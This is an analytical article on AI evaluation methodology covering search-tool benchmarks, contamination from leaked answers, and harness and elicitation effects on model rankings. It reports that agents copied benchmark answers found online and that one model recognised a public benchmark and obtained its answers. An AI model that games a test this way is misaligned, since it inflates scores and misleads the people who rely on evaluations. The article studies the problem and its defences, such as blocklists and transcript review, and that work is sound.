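In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, with and without each vendor's own search tool. Half the questions were about well-known facts, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers know, the models' training data ended before those dates. Every question had a fifth option, "Not enough information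 to answer", and choosing it counted as incorrect.

The models answered at least 98.5% of the well-known questions correctly without search. These are the results on the news questions.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Share of questions searched | Calls per answer with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | 92% | One |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | 90% | One |
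| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | Unknown | Two |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | 20% | Two |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% | 64%, unverified | Two |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast looked up nearly all the news questions but only 2 of the 200 well-known ones. Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions it searched. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although a search could have supplied the information. Its score of 42% mostly reflects how rarely it searches. Mistral would not necessarily be right 97% of the time if it always searched, because that figure covers only the questions it chose to look up.

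A question's wording affected whether the models searched. When a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok searched 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 82% without one. Mistral searched 34% of the time with a cue and 2% without. More than half of the news questions had such a cue, but only one of the questions about well-known facts did, so part of the models' apparent skill at recognising unfamiliar facts is a response to wording.

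The prompt in the search condition included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts the model did not know. Because of an error in the harness, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, so its selective searching was its default behaviour. The other models' search rates may partly reflect the instruction, and Mistral might have searched more without it.

A larger problem with the comparison is that Gemini, Mistral and Haiku needed two calls with search, while every model answered in one call without it. The first call used search to produce a free-text answer, and the second, without search, converted that text into one of the five choices. For Gemini and Mistral, the second call did not include the question or the options. The difference between conditions for these three models therefore combines the effects of search and conversion, and they had the smallest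 gains. Haiku chose "not enough information" after 79 of its 124 apparent searches. In 31 of those cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached the final answer.

The study is therefore good evidence that search greatly helps GPT-5 mini (46 points) and Grok (59 points) on recent news, but weak evidence about the other three models. Running the closed-book questions through the same two calls would have removed the confound. The harness should also have logged the search queries. It inferred searches from the structure of each response, and every Gemini response fit its rule for a search, so nobody can tell when Gemini searched.

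### Finding answers or confirming them

A model may be able to answer a question about recent facts without searching. When the five models chose to answer a news question without search, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four real options. Removing the options makes guessing harder, but models can still know the answers.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers take long searches to find. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%, gains of 28.5 and 49.4 points. A reader who saw only the scores with search would think the two models were about equally good at finding information.

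The closed-book runs differed in built-in reasoning as well as knowledge. The researchers turned reasoning off for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, left it uncontrolled for MiniMax and kept it on for the Kimi and GLM models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without built-in reasoning and 37.7% at maximum effort. The model's closed-book score of 20.4% on BrowseComp therefore probably understates what it can answer from memory, in which case its 49.4-point gain with search overstates what search contributes.

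Anthropic ran a similar control on Mythos Preview, which scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with tools and 24.0% with neither tools nor built-in reasoning. In closed-book replies longer than 5,000 tokens, the model worked through the possibilities using recalled facts. Among shorter replies, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorised answers. A closed-book score thus includes answers reached by deduction as well as by recall.

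In another test, *LiveBrowseComp* had models search a document collection with every page supporting the right answer removed. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with this search. The paper concludes that models mainly use search to confirm guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. The drop could also come from the prompts. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when unsure, while the search prompt given to most of them told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that finds no support and declines to answer is following the search prompt, but it scores zero. Repeating the test with the same instruction about guessing in both conditions would show how much of the drop comes from search.

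The analysis of the search records is more direct. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But information that first appears in the reasoning may be a guess rather than a memory, because a search for an unknown person has to start from some hypothesis.

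The study's new benchmark is meant to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, taken from sources such as film, earthquake and software-vulnerability databases. The researchers chose obscure facts because models may learn famous ones quickly. For example, the answer to one question is the title of an eight-minute film released in March 2026, and one clue is a production company named after a budgeting method. Checkers removed any question that could be answered from older pages or that any of three people solved within 30 minutes.

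Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, all 11 models scored 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp. The table shows scores for six of them, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | Recent facts | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
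| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. Together with the closed-book results, this is good evidence that knowledge from training accounts for a substantial part of BrowseComp scores. The evidence that this knowledge distorts rankings is weaker. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last place to sixth, but the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74. The correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, where memory can help on both, but with 11 models the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

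Recent questions also become less useful over time. A model trained in late 2026 may have text about the film in its training data, so evaluators need to repeat the closed-book run for every new model.

### Freezing the documents

Two search-enabled runs on different days use different versions of the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes this variation by pairing 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 misleading ones. In most of the paper's runs, a search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

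Fixing the documents made it possible to change the search engine alone. BM25 is an older method that matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to match meaning.

| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Gemini leads Opus with one search engine and trails it with the other, so a ranking of models tested under identical conditions may still hold only for the engine used. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. When Chen and colleagues skipped search and put all the evidence in the prompt, the score reached 93.5%. Most of GPT-4.1's errors therefore came from missing evidence rather than from misreading it.

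When a model can search, changing its effort level can also change how much it searches. Moving gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 42.9% and its average number of searches from 2.2 to 18.4. The accuracy gain therefore includes the effect of the extra searching.

Freezing the documents has drawbacks. To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. They dropped 436 of the 1,266 questions because o3 returned no usable evidence, a page would not download, or human checkers could not confirm the answer. The remaining questions are probably easier to document than the full set. The collection also has less irrelevant material than the web because its pages were gathered for these questions.

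They tested the second problem by adding about 9.7 million documents. With the stronger search engine, Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and the search engines ranked in the same order as before. They conclude that the small collection is large enough, but they tried the larger one on only two models, both of which scored about 10% at best. Newer work uses bigger collections. *CORE* (2026) includes a version of the benchmark built on 553 million web documents gathered independently by other researchers, and keeps only the questions those documents fully support.

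A fixed collection also doesn't stop models from answering from memory, since its facts only become more widely known over time. On BrowseComp-Plus, the six models in the blocked-evidence test answered between 19.7% and 44.5% of the questions at least once without tools. Fixed documents are better for comparing models or search engines with each other, but scores on them are poor evidence of how a product will perform on today's web, where pages may be new, badly formatted or missing.

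### Separating memory, search and code

Four runs on the same questions can separate what tools contribute from what the model can do without them. Let N be accuracy with neither search nor code, S with search only, C with code only and B with both.

| Subtraction | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| S − N | How much does search help a model that cannot run code? |
| C − N | How much does code help a model that cannot search? |
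| B − C | How much does search add for a model that already has code? |
| B − S | How much does code add for a model that can already search? |
| B − N | How much does the whole bundle help? |

As in the four-cell language design, the four runs also give an interaction:

(B − C) − (S − N) = B − C − S + N

Suppose a model scores 40% closed-book, 46% with search, 45% with code and 55% with both. The two tools together add 15 points. Search adds 6 points without code and 10 with it, so the interaction is 4 points. That could happen if some questions require the model to find a table and then calculate from it. The published pairs for Humanity's Last Exam give only the scores with neither tool and with both, which would show the 15-point gain but not how much comes from search, code or their interaction.

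Subtracting one run's score from another's works only if both runs have the same reasoning settings, token budget, answer pipeline and instructions about guessing. The code sandbox also needs to be offline in the code-only run, because otherwise a model can search the web by writing a program. Local files can cause the same problem. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a model searches the BrowseComp-Plus documents using only terminal commands and no search engine.

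Evaluators should keep the questions on which the model could search but didn't, because dropping them would bias the sample, as it would with non-compliant traces. To measure how well a model searches, rather than whether it chooses to, evaluators can require at least one search per question in a separate run.

Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. If search corrects 10% of the answers and makes 4% wrong, S − N is 6 points, the same as if it corrected 6% and made none wrong. Comparing results question by question distinguishes these cases, but answers can also vary randomly between attempts, so it helps to run each question several times without search. The questions a model never solves without search but regularly solves with it are the best evidence that it can find information it lacked.

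An evaluator who can do only three of the four runs should usually leave out search without code. The other three still divide the total gain exactly, since B − N = (C − N) + (B − C), and B − C measures what search adds to the toolset that many products now have. Estimating the interaction requires all four runs and, as in the language design, a large benchmark.

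## When search finds the benchmark's own answers

Most benchmarks are public, so a model that searches the web during a run may find a page with the question it was asked and the answer. Retrieving a benchmark's own questions or answers during a run is called *search-time contamination*. If the model copies the answer, the scorer marks it correct.

Training contamination, by contrast, occurs when the text a model learned from included the benchmark's questions and answers. It can raise a model's score with or without search. Search-time contamination affects only search-enabled runs, and it can begin long after training, whenever someone posts a copy of the benchmark. A closed-book run can therefore hint at training contamination but can't reveal search-time contamination. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, checked for both on BrowseComp. Without access to the web or local files,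 GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions, while the open-weight models tested averaged 1.5%. They attribute GPT-5.5's result to its broad knowledge, but a closed-book score can't distinguish memorised benchmark answers from facts learned elsewhere.

### Evidence or answer key

Search is supposed to find evidence, such as a treatment guideline from which a model can work out which drug a patient needs. A model that instead finds the exam question on a flashcard site, with "C" marked as the answer, has not used search properly. It is harder to judge a model that finds the article on which the question was based.

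Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave the first formal description of the problem. They count a retrieved source as contamination if it contains clues to the answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". This definition excludes the original article, because the benchmark was derived from it, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, count the article as one of their three types of leak.

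PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions drawn from the abstracts of biomedical papers. In its standard form, the benchmark supplies each abstract without its conclusion. Wang and colleagues gave 100 of the questions to Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that can search the PubMed database of medical papers. In their appendix they report leaks on 65 of the questions, but in their main text they give the figure as 78%. A doctor asking one of these questions would want the agent to find the source paper. But an evaluator testing whether a model can draw the right conclusion from the data learns little if the model has already read that conclusion.

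Whether an article found through search is evidence or an answer key depends on what the score is meant to measure. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers and masks the key values in the papers it gives them. Without the masking, some agents scored at least 15% to 20% higher by copying the values instead of computing them. BrowseComp, by contrast, tests whether agents can find an obscure source page.

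The definition based on origin also misses some obvious answer keys. The questions in the Medbullets benchmark first appeared as practice questions on social media, so the original posts don't derive from the benchmark, but a model that finds a question and its answer there can still copy the answer. A more practical rule is to treat any page that pairs a test question with its answer as an answer key, whether the page or the benchmark came first. Evaluators can then decide before the run whether finding a source article counts as contamination, and report separately how often it happens.

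### Matching Hugging Face addresses

Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They logged every web address the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface", the name of a site where researchers share datasets, and the benchmark's name, such as "hle".

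By this measure, contamination affected 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA, depending on the agent. In some logs, the agent found a copy that a third party had uploaded and gave the listed answer instead of its own.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions. Because these comparisons involve different questions, Han and colleagues also reran the contaminated ones with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that did not appear in the first comparison.

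If 3.4% of questions are contaminated and accuracy on them falls by 15 points, the overall score falls by about half a point. That is much smaller than the gain from search, but it could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

Matching addresses on one site misses copies on other sites. To look for these, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have been legitimate evidence, though, and the date filter is unreliable for pages without a recorded date.

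### Three types of leak on six medical benchmarks

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They chose medical benchmarks because revision sites and forums often repost exam questions. They defined three types of leak, in increasing order of severity.

| Type of leak | What the search returns | How they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | The address of a benchmark, dataset host or exam site | Patterns in the address |
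| Question context | The question's wording or source, without the answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which requires long verbatim passages paired with the answer |

The first detector is broad. One of its patterns is "test", which would also match the address of a page about blood tests. The second searches for the question's wording, so it can miss a source article that is worded differently, even though the definition includes such articles.

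The third is the most reliable. Human checkers confirmed 94.9% of the explicit leaks it found on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. On part of Medbullets, they confirmed all of its detections and found that it had caught 83.3% of the real leaks, of which there were at most a dozen.

The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba whose searches and reasoning are fully visible. The last column of the table below gives the most that the detected explicit answers could have added to the score, assuming the agent would have got all those questions wrong without the leak.

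| Benchmark | Questions | Without search | With search | Gain (points) | Questions with an explicit answer | Upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.28 | 34 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.90 | 42 | 7.5 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.87 | 507 | 23.0 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.02 | 9 | 2.7 |
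| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.16 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.39 | 3 | 2.0 |

On MedXpertQA, the detected answer keys can explain almost none of the 12-point gain from search. Unless the detector missed a great many leaks, search helped in some other way. On MedQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, which are older and more widely copied, the detected answer keys could explain the entire gain.

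Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on the 149-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the score on all the questions, 24.83%, and the score on those where the search returned no benchmark-related web address, 20.78%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add at most 2.0 points, so the 4% figure overestimates how much it gained by copying.

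### How much of the MedMCQA gain came from leaks

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, is the most contaminated of the six benchmarks. The agent retrieved explicit answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions (24.3%) and got 481 of those 507 right. Search raised the agent's total by about 311 correct answers, so the leaks look large enough to account for the whole gain.

That would require the agent to have gotten nearly all of these questions wrong without search. In the extreme case, all of the roughly 1,514 questions it solved without search would be among the 1,582 with no explicit leak. It would then have solved 96% of those 1,582 without search but only about 85% with it, which is implausible.

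It is more realistic to assume that, without search, the agent would have answered about 367 of the 507 questions correctly, matching its average rate of 72.47%. The leaked questions would then account for 114 of the extra correct answers, or 5.4 points, which is just over a third of the gain.

Even that overstates the effect of the leaks, because search might have found legitimate evidence on the same questions. With search, the agent solved about 85% of the questions without an explicit leak. At that rate, it would have solved 431 of the 507 questions with one, and the leaks would have added only 50 correct answers, or 2.4 points.

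Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, but the published averages don't show whether they were. The no-search results for the same 507 questions would settle the first estimate. Settling the second would require a rerun with the leaking pages blocked.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's provisional answers during each run. On MedMCQA, 19.25% were correct at the step where an explicit answer appeared, and 79.45% at the next step. Part of this jump comes from the scoring, which counts a step with no provisional answer as wrong. They also fitted a model from survival analysis:

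h(t) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h(t) is the rate at which the agent reaches its first correct answer at step t, and h₀(t) is that rate without any leak. Each x is 1 if that type of leak has occurred by step t and 0 otherwise. For explicit answers on MedMCQA, exp(β₃) is 2.27, so after such a leak the agent reached a correct answer at 2.27 times the rate without one. This is good evidence that the agent uses the answers it finds. The ratio doesn't show how many of those questions the agent would have missed without the leak, since an agent that copies an answer at step six might have worked it out by step ten.

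### Leaked questions may be harder or easier

On MedQA, the agent scored 88.03% on questions where its searches turned up benchmark-related addresses and 92.78% on the others. The gap probably reflects question difficulty more than any effect of seeing those addresses, because hard questions lead to longer searches, which have more chances to hit a benchmark page. Differences between the questions could also raise the score on the first group, because a widely copied question may cover a standard topic with plenty of good sources.

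Running the same questions with and without access to the leaks avoids this problem. Pang and colleagues did this on BrowseComp with five open-weight models. They counted a leak only if a web address or query matched a benchmark pattern and a judge model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question.

| Model | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those, leaks open | Accuracy on those, leaks closed | Overall, leaks open | Overall, leaks closed |
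|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

The effect on the overall score is the share of leaked runs times the fall in accuracy on them. For Agents-A1, this is 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 points.

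With the leaks closed, Agents-A1 did worse on its leaked questions than it did overall, so those questions were hard for it. Apodex-mini did better on its leaked questions than overall, so they were relatively easy. Comparing leaked with unleaked questions in the original runs would therefore have overstated the benefit of the leaks for Apodex-mini (about 17 points per leaked question, compared with 4.8 in the rerun) and understated it for Agents-A1 (about 32, compared with 45.1).

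The rerun has weaknesses too. The filters blocked GitHub repositories as well as dataset pages, so some of the drop in scores may come from lost evidence. Apodex-mini's 4.8-point drop amounts to about two questions. Closing the leaks also dropped Agents-A1 below Glasseeker-9B, Pang and colleagues' own model, for which they report no leak rate.

### Blocking pages and regrading answers

A blocklist stops the search tool from returning listed pages. Anthropic published the one it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. That list covers whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero, and single pages that discuss the exam, including a forum thread. With these pages blocked, the model has to solve the question some other way, and its answer needs no correction afterwards.

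But a blocklist covers only pages already found, and blocking whole sites removes useful pages as well. Access restrictions on the official dataset don't affect copies that someone has already reposted. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which the uploaders had also removed the *canary string*, a marker that lets developers filter a benchmark out of their training data.

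Blocklists are also designed mainly for models that find answers by accident. In 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had recognised a public search benchmark and obtained its answers. The OECD's incident monitor classes the case as a hazard.

Transcript review can catch leaks that get past a blocklist. For Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, another Claude model read every transcript, and staff checked the ones it flagged and marked confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic still combined a blocklist with transcript review for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, using Claude Opus 5 as the reviewer. Review depends on how well the detector works, and an improved version later found three more cases in the Opus 4.6 run, which lowered its score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

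Marking a leaked answer wrong assumes that the model would have failed without the leak, and Anthropic's correction of its BrowseComp scores shows that this assumption can be wrong. In a run where one Opus 4.6 agent delegated searches to others, the improved detector flagged 11 correct answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%. For the best single-agent run, Anthropic did mark the three flagged answers wrong, so it used different rules to correct the two scores.

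A rerun with the leaks blocked gives the better estimate of what the model can do without them. Marking confirmed cases wrong takes less work and gives a lower limit on the leak-free score, provided no leaks went undetected.

Dropping the affected questions is usually a worse choice, because it changes what the benchmark tests. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined a related leak in coding benchmarks, where the problem description names the file that needs fixing. This happened in 63 of 199 benchmark problems. The audit paired each problem with a control and dropped every pair in which either one leaked, about half of the pairs. The remaining benchmark problems had much shorter descriptions (172 words against 328), so a score on them measures performance on a different kind of task.

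### Sealed, private and fresh questions

The other remedies try to keep agents from finding the answers in the first place. Wang and colleagues recommend having every agent search the same sealed collection of documents. Evaluators can scan that collection for the benchmark's questions before the run, which they can't do for the whole web.

A restricted collection can still contain the answers. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60, while Valyu, which seems to search curated sources, did so for none. But Valyu had leaks on most questions that came from PubMed, which it does search. Leakage depends on how much the collection overlaps with the benchmark's sources, so a sealed collection of medical papers is a poor choice for questions written from those papers.

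A high leak rate need not mean a large gain. Gemini had a high leak rate, but its score on the MedQA questions rose only from 97% without search to 99% with it.

Keeping questions private prevents copies from spreading, but a search-enabled run sends the questions to the model's developer and parts of them to a search engine. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have applied to its private test set. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check for errors.

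Benchmarks that use new questions don't need to keep them secret. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), cites the argument that the only durable fix is to keep writing checkable questions about events after a model's training data ends. ArXivMath, for example, takes new problems each month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. But when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the June 2026 set, it could not rule out that the model's training data included some of those abstracts. In a search-enabled run, the model might also find the abstract a problem came from.

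## What makes two scores comparable

Two evaluators can both try to test a pair of models under the same conditions and still run different experiments, because one may give both models the same prompt while the other gives them the same tools or the same number of tokens. This choice can decide which model scores higher.

### Five meanings of "the same conditions"

Suppose model A follows instructions closely and reasons briefly, while model B reasons at length even when told not to. An evaluator tests both on the same mathematics problems and can keep any of five things the same. All the scores below are invented.

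| What stays the same | The run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Built-in reasoning is off, and the prompt asks for only the final number | 50% | 70% |
| Permissions | Neither model may write any working, so the evaluator forces the answer | 50% | 40% |
| Budget | Built-in reasoning is on, with at most 4,000 tokens | 80% | 65% |
| Search for the best setting | Each model runs at the best setting the evaluator could find for it | 85% | 92% |
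| Match with deployment | Each model runs as it would in a homework app that has to reply within ten seconds | 78% | 60% |

With the same prompt text, Model B scores higher because it works through the problem in its reply despite being asked for only the answer. It scores lower when the evaluator prevents this. It also scores lower with a 4,000-token limit and in the app, where it often runs out of tokens or time, but it scores higher when it can reason for as long as it needs.

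All of these results are correct. A school choosing a model for the app should use the last row, and a researcher studying what models can do without written steps should use the second. An evaluator who reports that model B scored higher than model A should also state what stayed the same between the two runs.

### The argument for one fixed mode

Many benchmarks use a single prompting mode for every model. The argument for this has three steps:

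1. A fair comparison of models keeps every condition constant except the model.
2. A prompt is a condition.
3. So a fair comparison keeps the prompt constant.

Fixing the prompting mode is ordinary experimental practice. It also makes a run easier to repeat and stops evaluators from tuning the test to suit a model they favour. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information or strategy. It leaves tools such as code execution off unless the published configuration declares them.

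Step 2 is the weak point because the evaluator chooses the prompt, but the prompt doesn't fix what a model does after reading it. Given the same request for a bare answer on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B often wrote long replies and Mistral Large 3 never did. Llama therefore did much of the test in a different mode from Mistral.

Keeping the prompt text the same is enough to support a claim about how models respond to a request, but not a claim about what they can solve without writing out steps.

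A fixed prompt can also suit one model better than another by accident. OPT scored close to chance on HellaSwag with one of two ordinary prompt formats, so an evaluator who used only that format would have learned little about the model.

Evaluators can avoid both problems and still hold something constant. They can give every model the same permissions and check that each model kept to them. They can apply the same rule instead of the same text, such as the OLMES standard's rule of running every model in two formats and keeping the better score. Or they can average scores over many wordings, so that no single wording decides the result. The argument therefore shows that something has to stay constant, but not that it has to be the prompt text.

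### The argument for best elicitation

*Elicitation* means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. The argument for testing each model at its best setting goes like this:

1. A score should be evidence of what a model can do.
2. A model shows what it can do only under conditions that suit it.
3. Different conditions suit different models.
4. So evaluators should test each model under the conditions that suit it best.

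GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for step 2. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

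Another harness, Schema, raised the score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with the same weights that had produced 13.3%.

The problem is in step 4. Evaluators can only test a model under the best conditions they have found, which may not be its best, and searching for better ones is expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses. Those twelve runs cost about $358,500 at retail prices, without any search for better prompts. Limited time can also restrict testing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2% at high effort, the only level tested because the testing window was short.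 This result doesn't show whether the model would have scored higher at another level.

Searching for the best settings also leaves fewer questions for scoring, because evaluators have to choose settings on one set and report scores on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70% to 80% of the items and report results on the rest. For a benchmark of 250 questions, that leaves 50 to 75 for reporting, which raises the standard error of a score near 50% from 3.2 percentage points to between 5.8 and 7.1. The exact split matters less for large benchmarks, according to the same guidance.

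These costs favour well-funded evaluators, especially developers. OpenAI knew which two settings to change because it trains and deploys its models with them. If a developer tunes the settings for its own model but runs a rival's at the defaults, the difference in scores partly reflects how well it knows its own model. An independent evaluator with a small budget will tend to report lower scores for every model, especially those that need unusual settings.

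Elicitation can also change what is under test. The highest Schema score, about 99%, comes from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game, Claude Fable 5 replayed those that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol used the same rule with two effort levels. Such a rule raises scores even if the second attempt is no better than the first. Suppose a model scores 60 or 90 on a game with equal probability, for an average of 75. If it replays the game after every 60 and keeps the higher score, its expected result is

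½ × 90 + ½ × (½ × 90 + ½ × 60) = 82.5

The extra 7.5 points come entirely from a second chance.

Best elicitation is still the right approach for measuring the most a model could do. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to assume that attackers will try many prompts and tools, so a low score with one fixed prompt would be falsely reassuring. A high score shows that the model can do the task with that harness, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right setting yet.

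Ranking models by best elicitation is fair only if each model gets a similar prompt search, with the same number of trials, the same spending limit and the same separation of tuning questions from test questions. The comparison then holds the search procedure fixed instead of the prompt.

### ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026

By November 2026, which model led on ARC-AGI-3 could depend on the choice between ARC Prize's two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes between moves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning.

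| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The Standard scores and the adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a slightly lower Standard score, 79%, which would still be well ahead of Astra. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above both Standard figures.

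Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 points with the adapter. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface that favours no provider, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

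OpenAI had argued for the adapter's approach in July, saying that its models keep their reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards it doesn't test the models as people use them. It recommended evaluations with these settings to anyone comparing models. The argument is good for people who will use those products, but the recommended settings run through OpenAI's own interface, and a company that builds its own agent may manage context differently.

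The two sides disagree about whether a minimal interface is neutral. If developers train some models to rely on preserved reasoning and others to write thorough notes, discarding the reasoning hurts the first group more, even under the same rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it did, the July conditions were unequal even by the standard of equal permissions.

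ARC Prize's aim of treating humans and models alike doesn't settle which harness to use. People remember why they made a move, which supports letting models keep their reasoning. But the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats results from a third harness, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

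The Standard scores are reasonable evidence that Fable 5.2 plays better than Astra when each has only its own notes. The adapter scores don't support a ranking because all three models are near the top of the scale, and changing only the effort level moved the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score by 3.2 points in that harness, more than the gap between Fable 5.2 and its rival. ARC Prize also reports only a single run.

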